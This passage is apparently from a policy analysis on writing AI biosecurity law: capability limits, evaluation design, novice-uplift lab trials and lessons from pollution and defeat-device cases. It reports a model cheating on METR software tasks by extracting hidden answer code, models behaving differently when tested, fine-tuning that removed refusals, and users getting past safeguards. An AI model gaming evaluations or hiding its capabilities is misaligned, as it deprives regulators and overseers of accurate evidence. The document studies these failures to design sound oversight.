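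The remaining objection is that companies can move the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and the latest revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that the model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Two weeks after it took effect, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was still below CB-2. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether the model would have crossed the old threshold, but it is hard to tell. OpenAI's 2025 revision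 also removed its two lowest levels and stopped treating persuasion as a category with thresholds.

None of this shows bad faith. Thresholds written in 2023 were partly guesses, and a company that never revised them would be ignoring what it had learned. But it does show why someone other than the company should set the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, though regulators may not be ready to do so. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should begin with broad principles and close oversight, because regulators are currently better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They expect the rules to become more specific as regulators gain expertise.

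A drafter who accepts both points could let developers propose the numerical limit and let the regulator approve or replace it. Any change to the limit should apply only to models that nobody has tested yet, so that a developer cannot see a result and then ask for a different limit.

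## Testing a model against a capability limit

The second draft of clause B limits how much a model may increase the share of novices who complete a set of tasks. Only a trial with human volunteers measures that increase directly, so a regulator will be tempted to use one of the cheaper tests that developers already run.

| Kind of test | What it measures | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
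| Multiple-choice questions | Knowledge of facts close to weapons work | Over $200,000 to write | Reasoning and practical work |
| Expert troubleshooting questions | Ability to work out why an experiment failed | About $400,000 to write | Whether a novice would ask the right question and could act on the answer |
| Agentic tasks | Ability to do the computer-based parts of laboratory work | Expert time to design, then computing | Work done by hand |
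| Trial in a laboratory | Whether novices succeed more often with the model | $1.9 million | Small effects, and models released since |

The cost figures for the troubleshooting questions and the trial come from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and helped to run the trial. Reusing a set of questions on a new model costs very little, whereas a trial needs new volunteers each time. But most sets of questions become too easy for new models within months, and then someone has to write harder ones.

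### Written tests

The multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used is the biology part of WMDP, which has 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that lacks the facts probably can't help with a weapon, but one that knows them may still be unable to combine them into steps that work. A regulator could therefore use such a test to excuse low-scoring models from more expensive testing, but it would have to give the models a search tool first.

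The Virology Capabilities Test is harder. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote it to find out whether someone can diagnose a failed experiment, a skill that textbooks teach badly. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22%. Recent models scored between 55% and 61%. Biology novices using a model scored only 28%, so a model's score can greatly overstate how well a beginner can do with its help.

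A law that refers to this test must specify the version. The Hindustan Times article describes 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, describes 279 and leaves out the 172 that require images. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which people averaged 40%. A limit set at "the level of a human expert" could therefore mean 22% or 40%. On another test in the same model card, about errors in laboratory procedures, 19 scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%.

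Written tests were enough to show that a model was safe when models did worse than experts, but they no longer are for the leading models. METR notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so the regulator needs a test that measures the risk of harm more directly.

### Agentic tasks and small samples

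An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a series of steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on practical molecular biology, including designing DNA sequences and operating a liquid-handling laboratory robot. The agents matched or exceeded a sample of human experts, and the researchers checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have used the tests on their models. Agents that can do this work make the need for manual skill a weaker obstacle, at least for someone with access to a robot.

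Long tasks take time to design and run, so testers may have few results. Suppose a model completes a task in 3 of 10 runs. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, goes from about 7% to 65%. If the legal limit is 20%, testers can't tell whether the model exceeds it. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to roughly 21% to 40%, which is just enough to show a breach. Computing time is cheaper than volunteers, so a rule can reasonably require hundreds of runs. These should cover many tasks, because a hundred runs of one task show only how good the model is at that task.

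### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to AI models affected novices' laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 volunteers with very little laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices and network.

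Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in biology. They had to find out which methods to use and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The tasks were harmless versions of the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team registered its main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

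| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. It also finished growing cells about six days earlier. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

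So few people finished the core tasks that, after seeing the results, the team also estimated the effect across all five tasks. In this estimate, having a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

People disagree about why the models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was also a cause. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials for assembling DNA, 27 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. This is an upper estimate of success at the manual stage, because the people who failed earlier might have gone on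 to make other mistakes. The results still suggest that the models' errors were part of the obstacle, and the researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of them.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the worrying results for growing cells may matter more than the reassuring result for the whole sequence.

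### What a trial can prove

Suppose the law prohibited models that more than double a novice's chance of success on a typical task. The trial's estimate of 1.42 is below that limit, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with a model that lowers the novice's chance, has no effect on it, or breaks the law. The trial could not show whether the model complied, so either the developer or the regulator would lose if it had the burden of proof. The law therefore has to state who bears that burden, because with evidence of this quality it will often decide the case.

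The second draft of clause B sets the limit at a rise of 5 percentage points, which has the same problem. The model group's completion rate on the core tasks was 1.4 points lower than the other group's, but a standard calculation puts the true difference anywhere from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher, a range that includes rises above the limit. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, and Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

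Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without models and 40% with them, and about 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. At the success rate that the internet group actually achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The number of people that a trial needs depends heavily on how hard the tasks are:

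| Rise in the success rate | People per group for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| From 20% to 40% | About 80 |
| From 20% to 25% | About 1,100 |

A limit on doubling takes the least testing when the tasks are fairly easy, but a limit in percentage points takes the least when they are hard. The drafter should therefore choose the tasks and the form of the limit together. Easy tasks also provide weaker evidence of whether someone could complete the whole process.

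Proving compliance can take even more people than detecting a breach. A model that actually raises the success rate from 5% to 7% is legal under the second draft, but its developer would need about 980 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below 5 points. Hong's trial cost about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, two groups of 430 would cost almost $11 million and two groups of 980 about $24 million, although some of the costs would not grow with the number of people. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions on a model could afford this, but a small firm could not.

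Companies could share the expense by testing several models in one trial with a single control group. METR considers staffing a bigger obstacle than money, because setting up the trial took four people more than a year.

Trials on a computer are easier to run and can give much clearer results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is above two, so the trial would have shown beyond reasonable doubt that the models broke a twofold limit on these tasks. However, a drafter who chose computer tasks for Schedule 2 might ban models that a laboratory trial could not show to be dangerous. Computer tasks also leave out the work done by hand. Of the 29 people with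 models in Hong's trial who used the right pieces and method, 17 still failed to assemble the DNA.

### The conditions of the test

Two competent testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if the law doesn't specify the test conditions, such as which tools the model may use. OpenAI has found that web browsing considerably improves scores on biology tests, so a test without it would understate what users can do with the model. However, a model that can browse may find the test answers online. When testing gpt-oss, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, ran a classifier to flag suspected cheating and had people review every flagged case.

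The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Whether that should count as exceeding the limit depends on the task. Someone writing software can try again at almost no cost and see immediately whether it works, but a failed experiment may waste a week. The rule should allow roughly as many attempts as a real attacker could realistically make, and should specify whether one success is enough.

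Elicitation effort is harder to specify. A tester who gives up early will report a low score, which suits the developer. Yet more effort doesn't always help. In Hong's trial, the participants who used the models most were no better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. In Zhang's study, the models often did better alone than with novices using them. The rule could require a minimum budget of expert time and computing, and require testers to try the best published methods. For a trial, it should also specify how much training the volunteers receive, since a terrorist group would have longer than four hours to learn to use a chatbot.

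The scoring method alone can determine a test's result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
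|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, the model would have been under it by the first method and over it by the other two. There are reasonable arguments for each method. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have shown considerable skill in finding the loophole. Leaving those attempts out removes many of the longest tasks. A law has to specify the method before anyone knows which companies it would favour.

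Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so a good result in a test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in use.

### Testing after retraining

Testers of an open-weight model also need to know how dangerous an attacker could make it by modifying it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI had already filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. It then retrained the finished model to be as dangerous as possible.

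The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. Then they trained it on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better.

The retrained model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The retrained model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models compared, though often by a small margin. SecureBio's tests gave similar results. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights would add little to the risk, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to do so. They acknowledge that they had not retrained the other open-weight models,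 so the comparison understated what those models could do.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the filter. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's biology data but had not filtered o4-mini's in the same way. Yet after the team trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability. A regulator who had inspected only the training data would have expected a bigger difference. Because the two models also differ in other ways, this is weaker evidence about filtering than the experiments that trained matched pairs of models.

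Wallace and colleagues did not try the most obvious attack on a filtered model, training it on the documents the filter removed, and they list this as a limitation of their work. O'Brien and colleagues did retrain their filtered models on hazardous papers, but on a far smaller budget. Schedule 4, which sets out the retraining that testers must carry out, should therefore require both training that rewards compliance and skill and training on the missing subject matter. It should also state a budget, because testing a model with a $50 attack measures something different from testing it with a $1 million attack.

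### Who tests, and with what access

OpenAI chose and carried out most of the gpt-oss tests itself. It published its methods in unusual detail, but a company whose product depends on the result should not be the only one to measure it.

Outside testers aren't necessarily independent either. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without guardrails and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says this review didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could remove that power by having the regulator choose the testers, paying them from a levy on developers, and protecting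 their right to publish conclusions.

Public laboratories could also do the testing. In late 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If such a laboratory decided which models could be sold, it would need rules to keep the companies' contributions from influencing its findings.

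The test questions should also be kept secret. If Schedule 2 prints them, a developer can prepare its model for exactly those questions, much as some carmakers programmed diesel engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Wallace and colleagues trained a model on WMDP's public biology and chemistry questions to raise its ability, but a dishonest developer could use the same questions to lower its model's score.

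For one test, OpenAI had scientists write out procedures they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online, then add errors for the model to diagnose. A regulator could commission tasks in the same way, publish a few examples, and keep the rest secret and replace them regularly. A company whose model fails needs a way to challenge the result, so an independent expert should be able to examine the secret tasks on appeal.

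Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to comply, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. A tester with only the released version might have concluded that the model lacked this knowledge.

For the closed-model exception in paragraph (3) of clause B, testers instead have to leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. The safeguards are worth testing carefully because 89.6% of the participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards.

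Finally, a result goes out of date even if the model doesn't change, because users learn better techniques and other people build tools around it. Four leading models came out while Hong's trial was running. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so an eight-week trial for every release is impractical. METR suggests running a large trial about twice a year and using it to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. The regulator could rely more confidently on a score from an agentic test once several trials had found that models with that score gave novices little help.

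With these safeguards added, clause B might continue:

> (5) Testers appointed by the regulator must carry out the tests under the conditions for tools, attempts, elicitation and scoring in Schedule 2.
>
> (6) The developer must give the testers a version of the model that does not refuse, and must not see the test tasks in advance.
>
> (7) The developer complies only if the whole 95% interval for the increase is below the limit.
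>
> (8) The regulator must have the model retested every [six] months while it is on sale.

Paragraph (7) puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives the developer a reason to pay for a large trial. A legislature that finds this too harsh could place the burden on the regulator for closed models, where a mistake is easier to correct. METR similarly argues that waiting a few months for the next trial may be tolerable if the developer can still tighten its safeguards, but not if the release is irreversible. For open-weight models, retesting under paragraph (8) comes too late, so the test before release has to include a wider margin for error.

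## Lessons from environmental law

American pollution law has relied on both kinds of rule since the 1970s. It also has a middle option, the "technology-based" standard. Despite its name, this standard usually sets a numerical limit on pollution rather than requiring particular equipment. The regulator works out how much pollution a plant would release if it used the best available equipment, and every plant in the industry must then do at least that well, by whatever means it likes.

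### Limits based on what a method achieves

Industrial waste water is the clearest example. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first studies an industry's practices, discharges, treatment methods and finances, according to its *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*. It then picks the best available technology that the industry can afford and sets discharge limits at the level this technology achieves. Plants have to meet the limits but don't have to install the technology. In 2012 the EPA had such rules for 58 industrial categories, including oil refining and coal mining, according to GAO's *Water Pollution* (2012), an audit for Congress.

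EPA's *Technology Based Effluent Limitations for Non POTWs* (2021) describes the same numeric limits as both "technology-based" and "performance-based". "Technology-derived limits" is a clearer name.

Technology-based rules appeal to regulators because they can be set without knowing how much harm each unit of pollution does. Congress at first wanted limits on toxic water pollutants and hazardous air pollutants to be based on the risk to health. But it is often hard to trace an illness to a particular discharge or to find a safe level of exposure. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, which defends technology-based rules, Congress replaced the risk-based approach in both fields because of difficulties like these. A legislature that tried to calculate a capability limit from a tolerated number of attacks would have the same trouble, because nobody knows how many groups are trying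 to carry one out. It would be much easier to find out what a good data filter achieves.

But such a limit may have little to do with the danger. Opponents of the water rules called them "treatment for treatment's sake", according to *Technology-based standards*, because a factory might have to clean up waste that a large river could absorb. A factory can also meet its limit and still harm a small stream, so the Clean Water Act adds stricter limits to the permits of individual plants where the water needs them. An AI law would need a similar backstop, because a limit based on the best filter would allow a model's release even if that filter left it dangerous.

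For AI, a technology-derived limit would be a capability limit set at the level that a well-filtered model reaches:

> Clause B (alternative). A developer shall not release a model that scores higher on the tests in Schedule 2 than a reference model that the regulator has trained on filtered data.

A developer could comply by filtering, by gradient masking, or by some method not yet invented. The regulator would still have to choose the filter for its reference model, and the limit could be close to chance with O'Brien's filter or much higher with the milder one that Chen and colleagues used. The Clean Water Act bases its limits for existing plants on what is "economically achievable". Similarly, the regulator of AI models would have to decide how much knowledge of ordinary biology a developer can reasonably be expected to give up.

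The size of the reference model is a bigger problem. A large model may work out answers that a small one can't, so it could exceed the limit even after perfect filtering. Training a full-size reference model would cost about as much as training a commercial one. The regulator could instead require a percentage cut, for example that filtering reduce a model's score above chance by at least a third. But someone would then have to find out what the model would have scored without filtering. Inspectors at a power station can measure pollution before and after the cleaning equipment, whereas a developer would have to train a second model or rely on a comparison between smaller ones, as under the "equivalent method" clause for filtering.

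The water rules also treat old and new plants differently. The EPA has traditionally based its most basic limits for existing plants on the average performance of the best plants in an industry. New plants usually face stricter limits because they can install the best equipment from the start. An AI law could apply a tighter limit only to models whose training begins after a certain date, since a developer can't cheaply filter the data for a model it has already trained.

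### When a regulator may prescribe the method

The EPA can't enforce a limit on a water pollutant without an approved test for it. Where numerical limits are not feasible, a permit can require management practices instead.

The Clean Air Act contains a more explicit test for choosing between a limit and a method. Section 111 (*Standards of performance for new stationary sources* in the U.S. Code) covers new factories and power stations. The EPA must set a "standard of performance" for each category, which is an emissions limit again based on what the best adequately demonstrated system can achieve, taking cost into account. Under subsection (b)(5), the EPA normally can't require a plant to use any particular technology to meet that limit.

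Subsection (h) provides an exception that lets the EPA prescribe a design, equipment, a work practice or a way of operating if it judges that a limit is not feasible to prescribe or enforce. A limit may not be feasible because the plant cannot send the pollutant through a pipe or chimney, perhaps because another law forbids it, or because measuring the emissions of a whole class of plants "is not practicable due to technological or economic limitations". Section 112(h) contains a similar test for hazardous air pollutants.

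The exception comes with conditions. Anyone may propose an alternative method, and if they show that it reduces emissions at least as much, the EPA must let the plant use it. The EPA must also replace the prescribed method with a limit as soon as a limit becomes feasible. A drafter could adapt all of this for AI:

> The regulator may impose a filtering requirement on a class of models only if it finds that testing them against a capability limit is not practicable. It must accept any other method that a developer shows to be at least as effective. It must replace the requirement with a capability limit once testing becomes practicable.

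Whether AI passes this test today depends on what the limit covers. If it covers what a model knows, testing is clearly practicable, so the regulator could not require filtering. If it covers how much a model helps novices, a $24 million trial is practicable for a leading developer but not for a small one. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA judge this separately for each class of plants, so an AI regulator might require small developers to filter and large ones to pass a test.

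The comparison with air pollution is weaker on measurement, because a meter in a chimney measures the pollutant itself, whereas a score on a written test tracks the danger only loosely. If practicability were the AI clause's only criterion for a test, an easy but misleading one would be enough to rule out required filtering. The clause should also require the test to predict what people could do with the model.

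Demanding proof that an alternative works equally well can make sense even when the rule exists because measurement is hard. In air pollution, one company may be willing to pay for measurements at one plant that would be impractical across an industry. In AI, it is easier to compare two models than to say how dangerous either is.

Section 111(j) also lets the EPA grant a waiver to a plant that wants to try a promising but unproven new system. The waiver ends no later than four years after the plant starts operating or seven years after the EPA grants it, whichever comes first. The EPA may grant only as many waivers as it needs to find out whether the system works. If the system fails, the plant can get up to three more years to comply. An AI regulator could use such waivers to let a few developers try gradient masking at full scale. It should probably restrict the waivers to closed models,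 where a failure is reversible.

For more than thirty years, US federal policy has favoured setting limits over prescribing methods. In Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, President Bill Clinton told agencies to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance" wherever feasible, and President Barack Obama reaffirmed the preference in 2011. These orders bind agencies but not Congress, so a statute could still require filtering. An agency that chose filtering without such a statute would have to explain why a limit was not feasible.

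There is less evidence for this preference than its long history suggests. In The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese wrote that they knew of no systematic study comparing the costs and benefits of the two designs for the same problem. They also quoted the White House budget office's warning that it is "misleading and inappropriate" to call something a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it.

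### Sulphur scrubbers

The budget office's warning applies to the best-known American dispute over a required technology, the one over scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust. Under the original rules of the 1970s, new coal-burning plants could meet their limit either by using scrubbers or by buying coal with less sulphur. In 1977 Congress changed section 111 to require that the standard for these plants include a percentage reduction as well as a limit.

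The EPA's 1979 rule put this into numbers. A new plant could emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat if it removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from its exhaust. If it emitted less than 0.6 pounds, it had to remove only 70%. Even a plant that burned low-sulphur coal had to remove most of its sulphur dioxide, so in practice most new plants needed a scrubber. The motive was to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal, according to a legal handbook cited in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001). Yet the same amendments added the ban on requiring a particular technology, subsection (b)(5).

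The national standard applied only to new and substantially modified plants because Congress worried about the cost of refitting old ones. A utility that built a new plant had to pay for a scrubber, while one that kept an old plant running usually did not, so utilities had a reason to delay replacing their dirtiest plants. The 263 of these that Congress eventually dealt with first emitted 9.3 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1985.

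In 1990 Congress repealed the percentage requirement and introduced tradable permits. From 1995, each of the 263 plants needed a permit for every ton it emitted. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't. In 2000 the programme expanded to more than 2,000 plants, under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what plants emitted in 1980.

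Many utilities switched to different coal once they had the choice. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers accounted for 45% of the reductions in 1995 and other fuels, mainly low-sulphur coal, for 55%. Railway deregulation had made this coal much cheaper to transport, so the reductions were not all due to trading. Forecasters had expected permits to cost $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase, but the price fell to around $100. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) describes a research review that found the programme cut emissions at a lower cost than a conventional rule would have.

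Popp studied how the two systems affected innovation. Inventors filed more patents on sulphur control before 1990 than after, although economists had predicted that trading would produce more innovation. He matched the patents with records of 180 scrubbers to test whether the inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run or better at removing sulphur dioxide.

| | Before trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
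| Sulphur-control patents granted per year | 71 (1979–1991) | 66 (1992–1997) |
| Gain in removal from one average patent, four years later | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Cut in a scrubber's yearly running costs from one average patent, four years later | $4,077 | $6,445 |
| New scrubbers that removed exactly 90% | 44% (1979 rule) | 12% |
| New scrubbers that removed at least 95% | 17% (1979 rule) | 73% |

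When the law required every new plant to have a scrubber, engineers invented ways to make scrubbers cheaper to run, but a plant gained nothing by removing more than 90% of its sulfur dioxide. Once plants could sell spare permits, each extra ton removed was worth money, and new inventions began to improve removal. Popp also considered whether the older inventions had been slow to spread. Even when he assumed that a patent took 17 years to have its greatest effect, the early patents made almost no difference to removal.

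The comparison has weaknesses. Only 26 of the scrubbers date from the trading period, and many of their owners could have bought cleaner coal instead, so the plants that installed them were probably those with the most to gain from a good scrubber. The 1990 law also gave extra permits to some plants that installed equipment able to remove at least 90% of the sulfur dioxide. Strict rules can also lead to innovation. Hounshell and co-authors found from patents in Japan, Germany and the United States that inventors developed controls for nitrogen oxides only after governments imposed stringent regulation.

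A filtering requirement could easily repeat this pattern. If the law demands 95% recall, developers have good reason to cut the cost of a filter with 95% recall but little reason to build one that reaches 99%. Under a percentage requirement, a developer whose model had learned very little dangerous biology would still have to reduce that knowledge by the required share, just as the 1979 rule made plants burning clean coal scrub their emissions. A rule that covered only new models would leave existing open-weight models in use, and no later programme could bring them under control.

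Clause B doesn't automatically do better. Scrubbers improved after 1990 because there was a reward for going further than the law required, and a plain cap offers no such reward. The draft of clause B accidentally creates one by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A trial needs about 980 people per group to clear a model that raises novices' success rate from 5% to 7%, but only about 300 per group to clear one that makes no difference. At $12,000 a person, testing the safer model would cost its developer about $16 million less.

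Permit trading would not work for hazardous knowledge. A ton of sulphur dioxide does roughly the same damage whichever plant emits it (though location matters somewhat), so a cut at one plant can make up for extra emissions at another. An attacker needs only one model and will choose the most helpful one available, so making other models safer would not make up for a dangerous one.

### Diesel engines that passed the test

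In the 1990s, heavy truck engines in the United States had to stay below a limit on nitrogen oxides in a laboratory test. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the test averaged an engine's emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their onboard computers switched to settings that improved fuel economy and performance and increased nitrogen oxide emissions.

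Seven manufacturers sold 1.3 million engines of this kind, which emitted up to three times the permitted level on highways, according to EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement*. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides and reports that it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. In October 1998 the companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties, about $64 per engine, and to spend more than $1 billion in all, at least $770 per engine.

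The manufacturers denied that they had broken the law. A commentator in Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, writes that they thought their only legal duty was to pass the test, and blames the EPA for testing modern electronic engines with outdated procedures. *Regulating Air Quality Through Litigation* suggests that the EPA sued because the country was missing its targets for nitrogen oxides and the agency needed large cuts quickly. Both explanations could be right, and the manufacturers could still have broken the law.

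The EPA could sue engine makers whose engines had passed the official test because American law also prohibits "defeat devices". The definition in the settlement with Volvo, published by EPA (2013), covers controls that make the emission system less effective in conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet. It makes exceptions for starting the engine, protecting the vehicle from damage, and conditions that the test already substantially covers.

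The settlements added new tests and emission limits, and the EPA later moved some testing out of the laboratory. Hamady and Duncan (2019), who worked at the agency, describe a programme set up in 2005 in which manufacturers measure truck exhaust on the road with portable equipment. But the programme covered only heavy-duty vehicles, and Volkswagen used a very similar trick in passenger cars for nearly seven years.

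Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* how Volkswagen avoided detection. Software in nearly half a million cars in the United States detected when the car was being tested and switched on emissions controls that were off in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers had to test some of their own cars after sale, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory. The software recognised both kinds of test, so neither programme found anything wrong.

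The discovery came from outside the government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had heard that some European diesels polluted much more on the road than in tests, and hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure cars in real driving. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. A BMW diesel in the same study met its targets, which showed that compliance was possible. Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault and said a voluntary recall would fix it. The EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015, and a week later warned all manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for defeat devices, so they could no longer assume that they knew every test in advance.

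Critics of the EPA thought this did not go far enough. PEER, an American campaign group, complained that the agency still relied on laboratory tests and was not monitoring emissions with the road data it already collected from diesel vehicles. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the rules still let trucks pollute more on the road than the laboratory limits implied.

For a drafter of clause B, the truck case matters more than Volkswagen, because the truck makers had an argument. If the law defines compliance as passing a test, a company can reasonably say that it complied when it passed. The drafter can prevent this by making the test evidence of compliance and adding a ban on defeat devices:

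> A developer shall not train or configure a model so that it shows less hazardous capability in testing than users could reasonably be expected to obtain from it. A model that passes the tests in Schedule 2 may still exceed the limit.

Developers will object that the second sentence leaves them with no certainty after they have paid for an expensive trial. This is a fair complaint, and the law could address it by fining only developers that knew, or should have known, that the test result was too low. The regulator would still need the power to stop sales of the model, regardless of fault.

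The ban would also be harder to enforce for AI models than for cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote instructions that investigators could eventually find, but a model might learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and there would be no such code to find. The ban is therefore not enough on its own, and testers have to look for the behaviour itself by varying the test conditions.

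The analogy is weakest after the product is on sale. A car pollutes on every journey, so a small team with a portable meter and two cars could expose a worldwide emissions fraud. People who misuse AI to build weapons are rare and hide what they are doing, so regulators have nothing comparable to measure once a model is in use. Several years without an attack would be weak evidence that a model is below the limit, because such attacks are very rare anyway.

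The nearest substitute is to let outsiders repeat the capability tests on the released model. They can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, which makes independent checks even easier than for cars, but the results may come too late to help. With a closed model, researchers can test only what the developer lets them use, and they may lose their accounts if they ask too many questions about viruses. A legislature could give approved researchers a right of access, comparable to the access the West Virginia team got by buying or renting a car. It would also need to set rules on what they may publish, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help someone use it.

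Penalties deter less when violations are unlikely to be discovered. Coglianese and Nash report a $14.7 billion judgment against Volkswagen, or about $30,000 for each affected car in the United States. Yet the company had cheated successfully for nearly seven years, even though anyone with the right equipment could check whether its cars met the emissions standard. An AI developer that hid a model's abilities would probably be less likely to be caught, and the Illinois AI law caps the penalty for a repeat violation at $3 million.

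## Lessons from product safety and bank regulation

Volkswagen could cheat on the official tests because it knew how they would be run. Many other laws depend on tests, and they differ in how much they leave to the firm. American law on medicine packaging prescribes the test down to the words the tester speaks. Before the Grenfell Tower fire in London, English building rules let manufacturers commission fire tests and choose which results to show. Large banks use their own models to measure their risk.

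### Medicine bottles and panels of children

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 requires about 30 categories of medicines and household products in the United States to come in packaging that young children find hard to open and adults don't. The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets the pass marks, but it "shall not prescribe specific packaging designs", according to eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, the government's online text of the regulations. A manufacturer can use a push-and-turn cap, a blister pack or a new design that passes.

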